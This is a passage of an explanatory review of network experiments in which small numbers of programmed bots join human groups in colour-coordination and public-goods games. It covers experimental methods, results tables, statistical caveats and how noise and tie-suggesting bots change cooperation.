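# How Small Numbers of Bots Change the Behaviour of Human Groups: Evidence from Network Experiments

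## What a network experiment with bots is

In a network experiment, researchers link a group of people through computers, control who can see or affect whom, and measure what happens to the group. Since the 2010s, some researchers have added bots to these groups. A bot is a software player that occupies a position in the game as a person would, but follows a programmed rule or a trained model. The main question is how much a few bots can change what everyone else does.

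The experiments belong to a wider field, which *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews across several disciplines. Its premise is that the behaviour of a group of people and machines cannot be predicted from the habits of either alone. The review sorts the research by situation: competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion (the spread of information or behaviour) and collective decision-making. It uses illustrative examples rather than a systematic literature search, so it gives no count of how often bots help or harm.

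### One session from start to finish

A session is one run of an experiment with one group. The colour game in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) is a good example because the paper's supplementary information describes the procedure almost second by second.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where workers do short tasks for small sums. Newcomers first had to match colours on the screen. Those who passed took a tutorial, which included a one-minute practice game against three dummy players, and then answered three multiple-choice questions about the rules and the pay. Anyone who got a question wrong was excluded. A "Ready" button appeared on every remaining screen 690 seconds after the tutorial began, and the game started 30 seconds later with the people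 who had clicked it. The game needed an exact number of players, so the software dropped any surplus at random and no game took place if too few people had clicked.

Each person then received a random position in a network of 20. A tie links two positions, and the players in them are neighbours, who see or affect each other. A player's degree is their number of ties. Shirado and Christakis built a new network for every session by adding positions one at a time, each with two ties to existing positions. These ties were more likely to go to positions that already had many, a rule called preferential attachment. Such networks have a few players with high degree, called central players, and many with low degree. The average degree was 3.7.

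Players chose green, orange or purple and could switch at any moment. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours, so a person with no clash in view might still have to wait, or change colour, because of a clash elsewhere in the network. Everyone earned $2 for turning up and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time. After five minutes without a solution, the game stopped and the bonus was zero. Nobody could take part in more than one session.

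In the sessions with bots, three bots replaced three people, leaving 17 humans. Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds, roughly how long people in a pretest took to click the right colour. The researchers did not tell the players about the bots, except in one added condition.

Getting enough people online at the same moment is hard. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, needed 24 at once and found that people left the virtual waiting room before the places filled. So they built a standing panel of 152 experienced players and messaged them the evening before with the next day's start times. When someone dropped out mid-game, the software repeated that person's last move, so a "human-only" session can contain a few automatic moves.

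Software now handles much of this. *Empirica* (Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes a free platform that has a lobby for early arrivals, supports artificial players, and lets researchers choose whether the game continues or stops when someone disconnects. *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform where researchers can set the numbers of humans and bots, and the bots' selfishness, attitude to risk and reaction time, on a dashboard without writing code.

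### Coordination games and social dilemmas

The colour game is a coordination game. Everyone gains if their choices fit together, but this is hard to achieve because each player sees only part of the network. A group can get stuck in a state where a conflict remains but no player can improve matters by changing only their own colour. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Ann's other two neighbours are orange and purple, and so are Ben's. Whatever colour either of them picks alone, they will clash with a neighbour. A solution may still exist, but it would require several players to change colour.

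A social dilemma has a different obstacle: each player gains by not contributing, though all do better if all contribute. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. In the rules that Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used, a cooperator pays 5 cents per neighbour and each neighbour receives 10 cents, while a defector pays nothing and provides nothing. A player has to make the same choice towards all neighbours. Take three players, each with ties to the other two. Ann's result for one round, in cents, depends on what the others do:

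| The other two | Ann cooperates | Ann defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +10 | +20 |
| One cooperates | 0 | +10 |
| Neither cooperates | −10 | 0 |

In every row Ann is 10 cents better off defecting. If all three reason this way, they all get 0, when they could each have had 10.

Suri and Watts used a version in which players choose how much to give. With an endowment *e*, a contribution *c*, a group of *n* people and a multiplier *a*, a player's payoff is

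*e* − *c* + (*a*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions).

The game is a social dilemma when *a* is larger than 1 and smaller than *n*. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 6, for example, each point put into the pool becomes two points for the group, but the giver gets back only a third of a point. On a network, the sum covers the player and their neighbours, and *n* is the player's number of ties plus one. In Suri and Watts's sessions, every person had five ties, received 10 points a round and played ten rounds.

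The type of game affects how far a bot's influence might spread. Suri and Watts point out that in a coordination game, a player whose choice clashes with a neighbour's gives that neighbour a clear reason to change. The neighbour's change then gives the next person a reason to change too. It is much less clear that a social dilemma has such a chain. Ann's table gives her no monetary reason to cooperate more when Ben does.

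### Where the method came from

Researchers ran the colour game with people before they added bots. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) had University of Pennsylvania undergraduates colour networks of 38 positions, using the smallest number of colours that would work. The students sat at workstations separated by partitions and could earn $5 for each success. They solved 31 of 38 runs within five minutes, half of those in 44 seconds or less. Kearns, Suri and Montfort compare the task to departmental scheduling, where events that overlap in time need different rooms and staff do most of the scheduling by asking one another to switch.

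The shape of the network made a large difference. On a plain ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the average run lasted 144 seconds. Adding 20 random shortcuts across the ring cut that to 66 seconds, even though each shortcut gave somebody an extra neighbour to satisfy. Six of the seven failures occurred on networks with a few highly connected hubs, the type that Shirado and Christakis later chose. Showing students the colours of the whole network, instead of only their neighbours' colours, sped up runs on the ring-based networks but slowed those on the hub networks, where all four runs with the full view failed.

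Kearns and colleagues also ran a simple computer procedure on the same networks. It picks a position in conflict at random, gives it a free colour if there is one, and otherwise gives it a random colour. Among the ring-based networks, the order of difficulty for the procedure was exactly the reverse of the order for the students. A simulation with plausible simple players would therefore have ranked these networks wrongly, which is a fair argument for using real people. On 181 occasions, a student with no conflict introduced one. This looks like a mistake, but many said afterwards that they had done it to get the group unstuck. The researchers could only observe these moves. Finding out whether they help requires controlling how often they happen, which is hard to do with people.

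Social psychologists have long controlled what some members of a group do by using confederates, people who pose as ordinary participants and follow the researcher's script. Solomon Asch tested conformity by surrounding participants with confederates who gave wrong answers about what they saw. Stanley Milgram had confederates stand on a pavement and stare up at a building, and passers-by looked up too. Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, argue that bots remove the limits of this technique. Human confederates do not scale to long studies or thousands of participants, and the researcher cannot easily vary their personalities or demographic traits. A bot follows its program every time, and other researchers can rerun the published code.

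Exact repetition lets researchers isolate the cause. If generous players have generous neighbours, either side may have influenced the other, or both may have responded to a third person. In some sessions, Suri and Watts fixed four players' contributions at the maximum or at zero in every round. Other players could not affect those contributions but could be influenced by them. Comparing sessions that differ only in the bots' rule isolates the cause even better. Economists have used computer players for some time, often to study strategic behaviour in general rather than machines. March reviews 90 such experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

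### Bot share, disclosure and sample size

Bot share is bots as a fraction of all players in a group. It was 3 in 20, or 15%, in the 2017 colour game and 4 in 24, about 17%, in Suri and Watts's sessions. Bot share can mislead because it ignores how many ties each bot has. Shirado and Christakis's 2020 study added 16 bots to groups of 16 people, a bot share of one half, but each bot was tied to only one person. Together the bots had about as many ties as three average humans, and their ties made up 11.8% of the possible connections in the network. A second experiment in the same paper added one bot with five ties to 16 people, a share of 6%. Both of these experiments added bots to the group, whereas the colour game replaced people with bots. Replacing people keeps the group the same size but leaves fewer humans. When bots are added instead, some or all of the humans gain an extra neighbour,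 so a human-only control differs from the bot sessions in more than the bots' behaviour.

What an experiment measures also depends on whether people knew about the bots. People react to a bot's moves, and if the bot is disclosed, meaning they have been told it is a bot, they also react to that label. Krafft and colleagues report that psychologists accept deception if the benefits justify it and participants learn the truth afterwards, while economists generally forbid it, mainly because people who expect tricks may behave differently in later studies. Suri and Watts did not tell their players because they judged the harm minimal and the causal evidence worth having. Players may still suspect an undisclosed bot. Almaatouq and colleagues note that Amazon's terms prevent researchers from knowing whether a worker has been in similar experiments before, and some workers have become close to professional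 participants.

Sample size causes the most trouble. Suppose 20 groups of 20 people each attempt a task, and 12 groups finish in time. This gives 20 observations rather than 400, because the members of a group succeed or fail together. The usual 95% margin around the 60% success rate is then about 21 percentage points either way. Treating the 400 people as independent would shrink the margin to about 5 points and make a difference that could easily be due to chance look reliable.

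For an outcome that varies within a group, such as each person's choice to cooperate, the effective sample size lies between the number of groups and the number of people. If *r* is the correlation between members of the same group, 400 people in groups of 20 provide about as much information as 400/(1 + 19*r*) independent people. The effective sample size is 400 when *r* is 0 and 20 when *r* is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 138.

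By this standard, the 2017 colour game, which had 4,000 participants, is a study of 230 sessions. Each comparison of one kind of bot with the human-only control uses 20 bot sessions and 30 control sessions. The 2020 study had 1,024 participants and eight sessions per condition. It tested changes in the cooperation rate with a sample size of eight, and its models of individual choices included a term for the session.

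Rounds can inflate a sample in the same way. Suri and Watts criticise Cassar's 2007 human-only experiment for comparing networks on contributions summed over 80 rounds. A group that starts high tends to stay high, so the sum magnifies chance differences in the opening rounds. Reusing people also makes runs less independent. The 38 colouring runs of 2006 all drew their players from the same 55 students, and Suri and Watts drew the players for their 113 runs from a panel of 152, some of whom played as many as 40 times. They found that experienced players contributed no more or less on average, which eases the worry about learning, but the runs are still not fully independent because they share players.

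### Neighbours, everyone else, and the group's result

A bot may affect its own neighbours, who see its moves and sometimes gain or lose money because of them. It may also affect people who have no tie to it, if its neighbours change their behaviour and their other neighbours respond. And it may affect the group's final outcome, such as whether the group solves the task, how many people cooperate in the last round, or which convention the group adopts. Each effect needs its own evidence, because neighbours can change without influencing anyone else, and changes in different parts of a network can cancel out.

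The final outcome can shift even when no person changes their behaviour. If four bots that always cooperate join 16 people, half of whom cooperate, the cooperation rate among all players rises from 50% to 60% even if every human acts as before. Tsvetkova and colleagues call this a first-order difference: the machines act differently from people, and their acts count towards the total. Second-order differences arise because people treat machines differently from other people, and because machines also interact with each other. Third-order differences include changes in how people act towards one another because machines are present, or because people suspect they are. To tell these differences apart, the researchers call for experiments that compare mixed groups with human-only and machine-only ones, and known bots with covert ones. In a social dilemma, a simple precaution is to count cooperation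 among the humans only.

To detect an effect on people with no tie to a bot, researchers have to choose the bots' positions deliberately. Suri and Watts first spread their four programmed players so that, in nearly every network, each person had exactly one as a neighbour. This layout measured the effect on neighbours cleanly but left nobody at a distance to compare them with. They therefore ran another 20 sessions with the four programmed players in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two programmed neighbours and others could be influenced only through another human. Suri and Watts compared the people two steps away from a programmed player with people who had held the same positions in all-human sessions.

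## Random moves that free a stuck group

In the 2006 colouring experiments, some students created conflicts on purpose to try to get their group unstuck. In 2017 Shirado and Christakis used bots to make such moves, which let them control how often the moves happened and where in the network. In the most successful of their nine bot conditions, the median group finished in less than half the time taken by groups without bots. The other eight conditions showed no clear gain.

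### Why a bad move can help

Suppose four players in a line, A, B, C and D, must each choose one of two colours and differ from their neighbours. Their colours are 1-2-2-1, so the only conflict is between B and C. If B switches to colour 1, B clashes with A instead, and if C switches, C clashes with D. A and D have no conflict and would create one by switching. No player can reduce the number of conflicts alone, although 1-2-1-2 and 2-1-2-1 would both solve the game.

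If B now switches colour at random, the colours become 1-1-2-1 and the conflict moves to A and B. A has no other neighbour, so it switches to colour 2 without creating a new conflict, which solves the game. B's random move helped by shifting the conflict to a player who could resolve it.

Larger groups get stuck in the same way. After 105 seconds of one of Shirado and Christakis's human-only sessions, every player had a colour that was among the least common in their neighbourhood, yet a conflict remained. The group did not get unstuck until about 245 seconds, and doing so required some moves that went against the players' local interest.

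The researchers call a move errant if it increases the player's own conflicts. Across the 30 human-only sessions, groups solved the network most often when their three best-connected players made errant moves at an intermediate rate, on 2 to 10% of their opportunities. This correlation comes from 30 groups split into three categories, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of their networks. Programming errant moves into bots removes that doubt because the researchers set the rate themselves.

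### The bots and the conditions

The researchers divided the 230 sessions of the colour game among 11 conditions. Every network had a solution, because each new position was added with only two ties, which left at least one of the three colours free. Some networks were much harder to solve than others. Twenty positions and three colours allow about 3.5 billion colourings, and between 6 and 13,824 of these were solutions, depending on the network. A network with six solutions has only one pattern, since swapping the three colours gives six versions of it.

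Thirty sessions had only people, and nine conditions had three bots in each of their 20 sessions. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot went through these steps, where *p* is its noise level:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below *p*, pick one of the three colours at random and ignore the neighbours.
3. Otherwise, count the neighbours' colours. If the bot's own colour is not the least common among them, switch to the least common one. If it is, keep it.

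Step 3 alone is a greedy rule that always takes the best local option. The noise level was 0, 10 or 30%. The researchers put the bots in the three positions with the highest degree (central), the three with the lowest degree (peripheral), or three random positions. The three noise levels and three placements together make up the nine conditions.

A bot with 10% noise picks a random colour on one decision in ten, or every 15 seconds on average. A third of these picks match the colour it already has, so it changes colour at random only about once every 22.5 seconds, or 13 times in a full five-minute game. At 30% noise, it does so about every 7.5 seconds. If a random change creates a conflict that the bot could have avoided, the bot usually undoes it 1.5 seconds later, unless a neighbour has moved in the meantime.

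People in the human-only sessions also made errant moves, on about 4.1% of their opportunities, counting one opportunity for every 1.5 seconds spent in a position they could not improve. A 10% bot changes colour at random on 6.7% of its decisions, and some of those changes do no local harm. The 10% bots therefore deviated only slightly more often than the people they replaced, while the 0% bots never deviated.

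The last condition had no bots. The researchers worked out every solution of the network in advance, chose one at random, and fixed the three central positions at their colours in that solution for the whole game. This requires complete knowledge of the network, whereas the bots knew only their neighbours' colours. In simulations, fixing three positions at random colours instead made 62% of such networks unsolvable.

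### One good result in nine

| Condition | Solved in five minutes | Median time (seconds) | *p*, compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 of 30 | 232.4 | |
| Central, 0% noise | 12 of 20 | 170.6 | 0.827 |
| Central, 10% noise | 17 of 20 | 103.1 | 0.015 |
| Central, 30% noise | 10 of 20 | 298.1 | 0.350 |
| Random place, 0% noise | 9 of 20 | 300 (limit) | 0.257 |
| Random place, 10% noise | 11 of 20 | 269.1 | 0.560 |
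| Random place, 30% noise | 10 of 20 | 297.3 | 0.362 |
| Peripheral, 0% noise | 10 of 20 | 267.2 | 0.517 |
| Peripheral, 10% noise | 13 of 20 | 159.3 | 0.579 |
| Peripheral, 30% noise | 14 of 20 | 70.6 | 0.285 |
| Central, fixed to a known solution | 18 of 20 | 133.1 | |

With central bots at 10% noise, the median time fell 55.6%, from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds. The *p*-values come from a log-rank test, which compares the share of groups that have not yet solved the problem at each moment of the game, so it accounts for both speed and failures.

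Making nine comparisons with the same control group increases the chance of getting a low *p*-value by luck. The standard cautious correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, which turns 0.015 into 0.135, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Shirado and Christakis guarded against this problem by first testing whether all the curves could be the same, which gave *p* = 0.024. This is decent evidence that some conditions differed, but it does not show which ones, and the difference could be between two kinds of bot rather than between bots and people.

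The success counts are weaker evidence than the times. The success rates, 17 of 20 and 20 of 30, differ by 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 23 points either way, and Fisher's exact test gives *p* of about 0.20. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of at least 30 points.

One analysis supports the finding more strongly. Each session used a new network, so some conditions could have had easier networks by chance. Adjusting for the number of solutions lowers the *p*-value for central 10% bots to 0.005, which is still just under 0.05 when multiplied by nine. Four other versions of the test, without this adjustment, gave *p*-values from 0.006 to 0.031, and none stays below 0.05 after the same correction. The result is plausible and fits the theory behind it, but 20 sessions are too few to settle it, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

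The median can mislead here. Peripheral bots with 30% noise had the lowest median, 70.6 seconds, an apparent cut of 70%. Twelve of those 20 groups finished within 90 seconds, but six never finished, and the log-rank test showed no reliable difference from people alone. Medians of 20 groups vary a lot when the networks differ so much in difficulty, and this applies to the 103.1 seconds as well.

Adding bots did not help in general. Across all nine conditions, groups with bots solved 106 of 180 networks, or 59%, while groups of people alone solved 67%. The success rate was 52% with 0% noise, 68% with 10% and 57% with 30%. Averaged over the three placements, the bots with 10% noise did about as well as the people they replaced. A greedy bot replaces a person who would sometimes have moved against their own local interest, so noise may work partly by restoring such moves.

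Shirado and Christakis also compared the bots with one another, using a model that estimates how much each factor multiplies a group's rate of finishing. Across all placements, and adjusting for network difficulty, groups whose bots had 10% noise finished at 1.73 times the rate of groups whose bots had 0% noise (95% interval 1.08 to 2.77). The estimated ratio for central placement by itself was 1.48 (*p* = 0.109), although the article's text lists it among the significant effects. The evidence for central placement comes from its combination with 10% noise.

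The same kind of model suggests larger gains on hard networks. If its logarithms are natural, its coefficients imply that a network with 24 solutions finishes at about 4.7 times the rate with central 10% bots as with central 0% bots. The advantage disappears at roughly 230 solutions. Random moves plausibly matter most where greedy play often gets stuck, but the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for the term that combines 10% noise with central placement runs from about 3 to 359,000. The model also leaves out the human-only sessions, so the larger gain is relative to other bots.

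The researchers found no significant difference between the fixed-colour condition and the central 10% bots (*p* = 0.675) and concluded that the two were equally effective. With 20 sessions on each side, they could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. Still, it is striking that bots with purely local information did nearly as well as an intervention that starts from a known solution.

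### How the bots changed people's play

A central bot could help by resolving its own conflicts or by getting people to play differently. Shirado and Christakis looked for changes in people's play by measuring how often the humans made errant moves and how long ties stayed in conflicts that no single player could resolve.

Central bots with 0% noise made the people around them less noisy too. Groups with these bots had fewer conflicts overall, but the conflicts that no one could resolve alone lasted longer, particularly around people with a moderate number of ties. The bots gave their neighbours little reason to move, and the group got stuck close to a solution.

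At 30% noise, the whole network became unstable, and even people with few ties made more errant moves. There were more conflicts than in the human-only sessions. A person whose neighbours keep changing colour has to keep reacting, and a good local arrangement seldom lasts long enough to spread.

When bots moved at random 10% of the time, people in central positions made more errant moves than usual and people at the edge made fewer. Groups had fewer conflicts and spent less time in unresolvable ones than human-only groups did. Unresolvable conflicts also took up less time between pairs of people who weren't connected to a bot, so the researchers conclude that the benefit spread through the group.

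There is fairly good evidence that the bots changed how their own neighbours behaved. In a model that allows for differences between sessions, each additional bot neighbour raised a person's odds of an errant move by about 20% at 10% noise and about 14% at 30%, with no visible effect at 0%. A person who sees a neighbour change colour for no apparent reason may have to try something new, which may disturb someone else's arrangement.

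The evidence for a cascade beyond the bots' neighbours is weaker. The conflict measure adds up seconds over the game, and groups with central bots that moved at random 10% of the time finished sooner, so ties everywhere had less time to accumulate conflict. Some of the drop on distant ties would appear even if nobody there had changed their behaviour. Few people were far from a bot, either. Central bots typically had six or more ties each, so the three bots in a group typically had at least 18 ties in total, in a group with 17 people. The bots made up 15% of the players but held about a quarter of all tie ends.

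After the game, players rated their satisfaction with their neighbours' actions on a five-point scale, and the noisier the bots next to them, the lower the ratings. They preferred bots with 0% noise to bots with 10% noise, even though the latter helped the group more. A neighbour's random move annoys a player immediately, but the player sees the solution it makes possible only later, if at all.

### Has anyone repeated it?

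No one appears to have independently repeated the colour game with noisy bots. The closest thing to a repeat is a condition the researchers added themselves, in which another 340 people knew which players were bots. These groups took about as long as the groups that did not know. The added condition reused the networks from the successful condition and had no new human-only control.

The 2017 result nevertheless remains the standard reference. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) uses it as the representative example of coordination in groups of people and machines. For random colour choice, *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs* (Jones and Winkeler, 2026) cites only this experiment and one set of simulations. The main claim about noisy bots in human groups still rests on a single condition with 20 sessions.

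Jones and Christakis (2024) later tested noise in a different coordination game and found that it did harm. For *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus*, they recruited 3,456 people in 216 groups of 16. Everyone in a group had to settle on the same colour, red or blue, within five minutes. Half the group earned $1.25 if the group chose red and $0.75 if it chose blue, and for the other half the amounts were reversed. Each player had four neighbours. The experiment used no bots. The software created noise by sometimes showing a player the wrong colour for a neighbour, and it reselected the affected ties every 15 seconds.

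Without noise, 24 of 72 groups reached agreement. When each eligible tie had a 5% chance of being false, 18 of 72 did, and at 10% only 9 did. The groups that did agree took longer with noise. Jones and Christakis explain the difference from the 2017 result by saying that noise is useful when it breaks up gridlock, and that their players were already willing to give way. Even when only one of their four neighbours had the colour they did not want, players chose it more than 10% of the time.

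That explanation may be right, but two thirds of the groups without noise failed, so something was preventing them from coordinating. The noise also differed from that in the 2017 experiment. When a bot changes colour at random, its neighbours adapt to a colour it really has, whereas a false display leads players to adapt to something that is not there. The experiment therefore does not contradict the 2017 result, but it does rule out the idea that small amounts of noise help coordination in general.

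Incentives may matter as well. In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary published alongside the original experiment, Gächter (2017) compares the colour game with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose a stag or a rabbit. The rabbit is safe, but a hunter who chooses the stag gets nothing unless the other chooses it too. A partner who sometimes errs therefore makes the stag a riskier choice. Models with occasional mistakes predict that players end up with the rabbit, and they do in experiments with large groups where everyone plays everyone else.

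Everyone's bonus in the colour game depends on when the whole network is solved, not on local conflicts, so a player who gives up a conflict-free position loses no more than the others do. Gächter suggests repeating the experiment with rewards for local as well as global success, as in a supply chain where each firm profits from its own arrangements. People might then refuse to move when a bot disturbs them. He also notes that central players matter in stag hunts on networks, where the best outcome becomes more likely as players have more ties, which is a reason to take the advantage of central bots seriously.

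Simple bots also helped human groups with a less closely related task, creative work with words, in the experiment reported in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*. The bots added ties to the network, so some of the benefit may have come from people being better connected rather than from the bots' behaviour.

### Which kind of randomness works

The 2017 bots could make a random move at any time, whether or not they were in conflict. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) used simulations to compare this with more selective rules. All the players were programs, and all the networks could be solved with two colours. Some players followed a rule that included randomness, and the rest were greedy.

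Under the randomness-first rule, a player picks a random colour with probability *p* before looking at anything else, as the 2017 bots did. Under the memory-0 rule, a player considers a random move only when no colour would free it of conflict. The memory-1 rule also requires that no neighbour changed colour in the previous cycle, so a player waits to see whether the problem is already being resolved.

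The difference shows up in the smallest network on which their greedy players can get stuck, which Jones and colleagues call a bowtie. Two middle players are tied to each other, and each also has two outer neighbours with no other ties. Suppose both middle players have colour 2 and all four outer players have colour 1. A middle player that switches removes one conflict but creates two, so a greedy player keeps its colour.

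These programs would not get stuck in the earlier example of four players in a line, because they choose at random when two colours are equally bad. B would eventually switch and free the line. The 2017 bots kept their colour in a tie, so a 0% bot in B's place would never have switched. No condition in 2017 had a bot that broke ties at random but never made a locally harmful move, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of breaking ties at random from the benefit of moves that temporarily make things worse.

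If the starting colours and the order of moves are random, a bowtie with only greedy players gets stuck in 29 of 120 cases, about 24%. Under the randomness-first rule, one random player anywhere is enough to free it eventually. If an outer player switches to colour 2, its middle neighbour has two neighbours with colour 2 and only one with colour 1, so the middle player switches to 1. The other outer player on that side then switches to 2, and the network is solved. Under the memory rules, the outer players have no conflict and never move at random, so the random player has to be one of the two in the middle.

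If each player is of the random type with probability *ρ*, the chance that the bowtie stays stuck is

(29/120) × (1 − *ρ*)⁶ for the randomness-first rule, and

(29/120) × (1 − *ρ*)² for the memory rules.

At *ρ* = 0.15, the share of bots in the 2017 experiment, this is about 9% and 17%. When there are few random players, they are more useful if they act anywhere and at any time, because the conflict will usually be somewhere else. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may be why three bots in a group of 20 could have such a large effect.

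They then simulated networks of 50 and 500 players with an average degree of 2 or 20, and counted a network as unsolved if it had not been solved within 10,000 cycles. When most players used the random rule, the ranking reversed. Randomness-first players kept disturbing parts of the network that were already fine, and on large networks with few ties no setting of the rule worked well. Memory-1 players solved almost every network, whatever its size or density, provided nearly all players followed that rule. At an average degree of 20, randomness-first noise only made networks harder to solve, because each player could already see enough to choose well and each random move upset many neighbours.

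So the right amount of noise depends on how many players add it. A rule that works for three bots among 17 people could fail in a group made up mostly of such bots. This prediction comes from simulations with two colours and no people. Jones and colleagues point out that the bowtie analysis no longer works with three colours, where the smallest stuck networks are much larger, and that nobody knows which rule best matches the random moves people make.

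Jones and Winkeler have since developed a way to measure how prone a network is to getting stuck when the goal is for everyone to agree. Their procedure counts the possible states of strict gridlock in any network. A group is in strict gridlock if at least two colours are in use and every player already has the colour most common among their neighbours. A fully connected group has no such states. In any other connected network of three or more players, each colour in a gridlock must be held by at least three players.

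The six-player bowtie has two such states when there are two colours. In both, each middle player agrees with its two outer neighbours, but the two halves disagree. Swapping the colours on alternate players turns the agreement game into the colouring game, so these states correspond to the ones where the greedy players get stuck in the simulations. Counting stuck states before an experiment would show in which networks noise could help free a stuck group, but not how often people would fall into those states or how long they would stay.

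### Bots modelled on people

Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, tested bots that, unlike the 2017 bots, were designed to play like people. Groups with these bots did worse than all-human groups.

The game had 30 players in three colour teams of ten, scattered over a network in which nobody had more than five ties. Each team aimed to form one connected cluster. In each round, players of one colour could ask a neighbour of another colour to swap places, and the neighbour could accept or refuse. A game lasted at most 15 rounds. A player earned 5 points when their own team had a cluster of six or more, another 7 when it reached nine, and 4 for each other team that reached nine, for a maximum of 20. Players could lose these points if a cluster broke up.

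To build the bots, the researchers fitted a model to people's decisions in an earlier version of the game, in which everyone was paid for the progress of all teams together. The bot gave each possible swap a weight

*w* = exp(*λ* + *α* × own cluster size + *β* × neighbour's cluster size + *δ* × average cluster size of the other neighbours with that neighbour's colour)

and chose the swap with probability *w*/(1 + the sum of all the weights). The 1 stands for staying put. The Greek letters are constants estimated from people's play. A bot could thus make different choices in the same situation, though its rule never changed.

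Thirty volunteers at Aalto University in Finland first played four games without bots and reached the maximum score in all of them. The researchers then split them into two sets of 15 and secretly added 15 bots to each. One set played five games with three teams, each made up of five people and five bots. The other played four games with one team of people, one team of bots and one mixed team. Neither arrangement reached the maximum on average within 15 rounds, and the one with three mixed teams did worst. In 100 simulated games, bots playing only with each other did better than the groups that mixed people and bots.

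Takko and colleagues had expected the opposite, because their simulations suggested that the bots would create more movement and speed things up. Movement did increase, with about 90 and 86 swap requests per game in the two mixed arrangements, compared with 61 with people only. But the bots were pursuing the goal of the earlier game. They kept asking for swaps to build complete clusters of ten, which broke up clusters that were already earning points. People adapted somewhat, becoming more willing to accept swaps once their own team had its points.

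This small study had 13 games with people, all from one pool of 30 volunteers. The human-only games always came first, so tiredness or the change of group could have affected the results. In the arrangement with three mixed teams, some players had earned their full reward before the last game and had less reason to try. Bots were also half the group, so the study provides little evidence about what a few bots do.

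In their review, Tsvetkova and colleagues compare this result with the 2017 colour game and suggest that simple random bots may help more than bots that imitate people superficially and cannot learn. The two experiments do not test that comparison, because they used different games and very different bot shares, and the Finnish bots also chose at random, with weights taken from people's behaviour. The Finnish bots' more obvious fault was that they had learned from people who were paid for something else. A direct test would use noisy greedy bots and imitation bots in the same game, with the same positions and bot share, and would train the imitation bots on people who had the same incentives as the players they join.

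## Bots that suggest whom to connect with

In the colour game the network stayed fixed, and a bot could influence people only through the colours it picked. In Shirado and Christakis's 2020 study, bots instead offered people chances to make or cut ties with one another. The people faced a social dilemma, in which cooperation usually fades over time. Cooperation rose under one rule for choosing the offers, but fell to less than half its starting level under another rule that looks kinder.

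### A public goods game with changing ties

Shirado and Christakis divided 1,024 participants into 64 groups of 16 and assigned eight groups to each of eight conditions. At the start, about 30% of possible ties between people existed, so the average person had 4.4 human neighbours, whom they knew by labels such as "j2". Everyone received $1 and played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. As in the example with Ann, cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. The average bonus was $9.50.

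After each round, people learned what their neighbours had done, and some of them could then change a tie. The software randomly picked 5% of all pairs of people, about 6 of the 120. One person in each chosen pair could cut the tie between them, or create one if they had none, and the other could not object. The person deciding could see whether the other had cooperated in the last round.

A tie between a cooperator and a defector cost the cooperator 5 cents a round and earned the defector 10. A tie between two cooperators earned each of them 5 cents, and a tie between two defectors earned neither anything. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so a cooperator who wanted to stop paying just one defector had to cut the tie. At the 5% rate, the average player got to decide on one tie every three rounds.

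Earlier experiments without bots suggest that this is too slow. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that people kept cooperation high when they could change their ties often, but not when they could do so only rarely. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, compared nine rates of tie change in 90 sessions with 1,529 people. Cooperation held up best when 70% of pairs could change their tie in each round. It visibly declined at 30%. It also declined at 100%, because defectors reconnected with cooperators faster than the cooperators could drop them.

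### Three rules for making an offer

Most of the bot conditions in 2020 used 16 bots, each tied to a different person. These bots never had ties to one another, and in all but one condition they always cooperated. In every round, each bot could offer its human neighbour one extra chance to change a tie with another person, which the neighbour was free to ignore. The rule for choosing that other person differed between conditions:

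- **Random:** the bot picked anyone, whatever they had done in the last round. The neighbour could cut the tie if there was one or create it if there was not.
- **Linking:** the bot offered a new tie to someone who had just cooperated.
- **Cutting:** the bot offered to cut an existing tie to someone who had just defected.

The bots made these offers to both cooperators and defectors. Shirado and Christakis name the rules by how the bots treat defectors, calling the linking rule "engaged" and the cutting rule "disengaged".

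| Condition | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, last round | *p* for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | 0.024 |
| Random offers | 67.2% | 68.1% | 0.872 |
| Linking offers | 69.9% | 31.7% | below 0.001 |
| Cutting offers | 60.4% | 79.4% | 0.020 |

All the percentages count humans only. The cutting rule also worked in an added condition where people knew which neighbours were bots.

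Two further conditions had 16 bots that made no offers. In one, the bots always cooperated. In the other, they played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their human neighbour's last choice. Neither stopped the decline. In the researchers' model of individual choices, the odds that a person cooperated fell by about 12% a round with either kind of bot, compared with 13.5% without bots. Cooperation collapsed even though an always-cooperating bot gave its neighbour 10 cents a round, or $3 over the game, and set a steady good example. This rules out the money and the example as simple explanations of the cutting result.

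### Why linking people to cooperators backfires

Introducing a defector to a cooperator gives the cooperator one more neighbour who takes 10 cents and gives nothing, even though it sounds like a way to reform the defector. Under the rules of this game, the cooperator could not refuse the connection.

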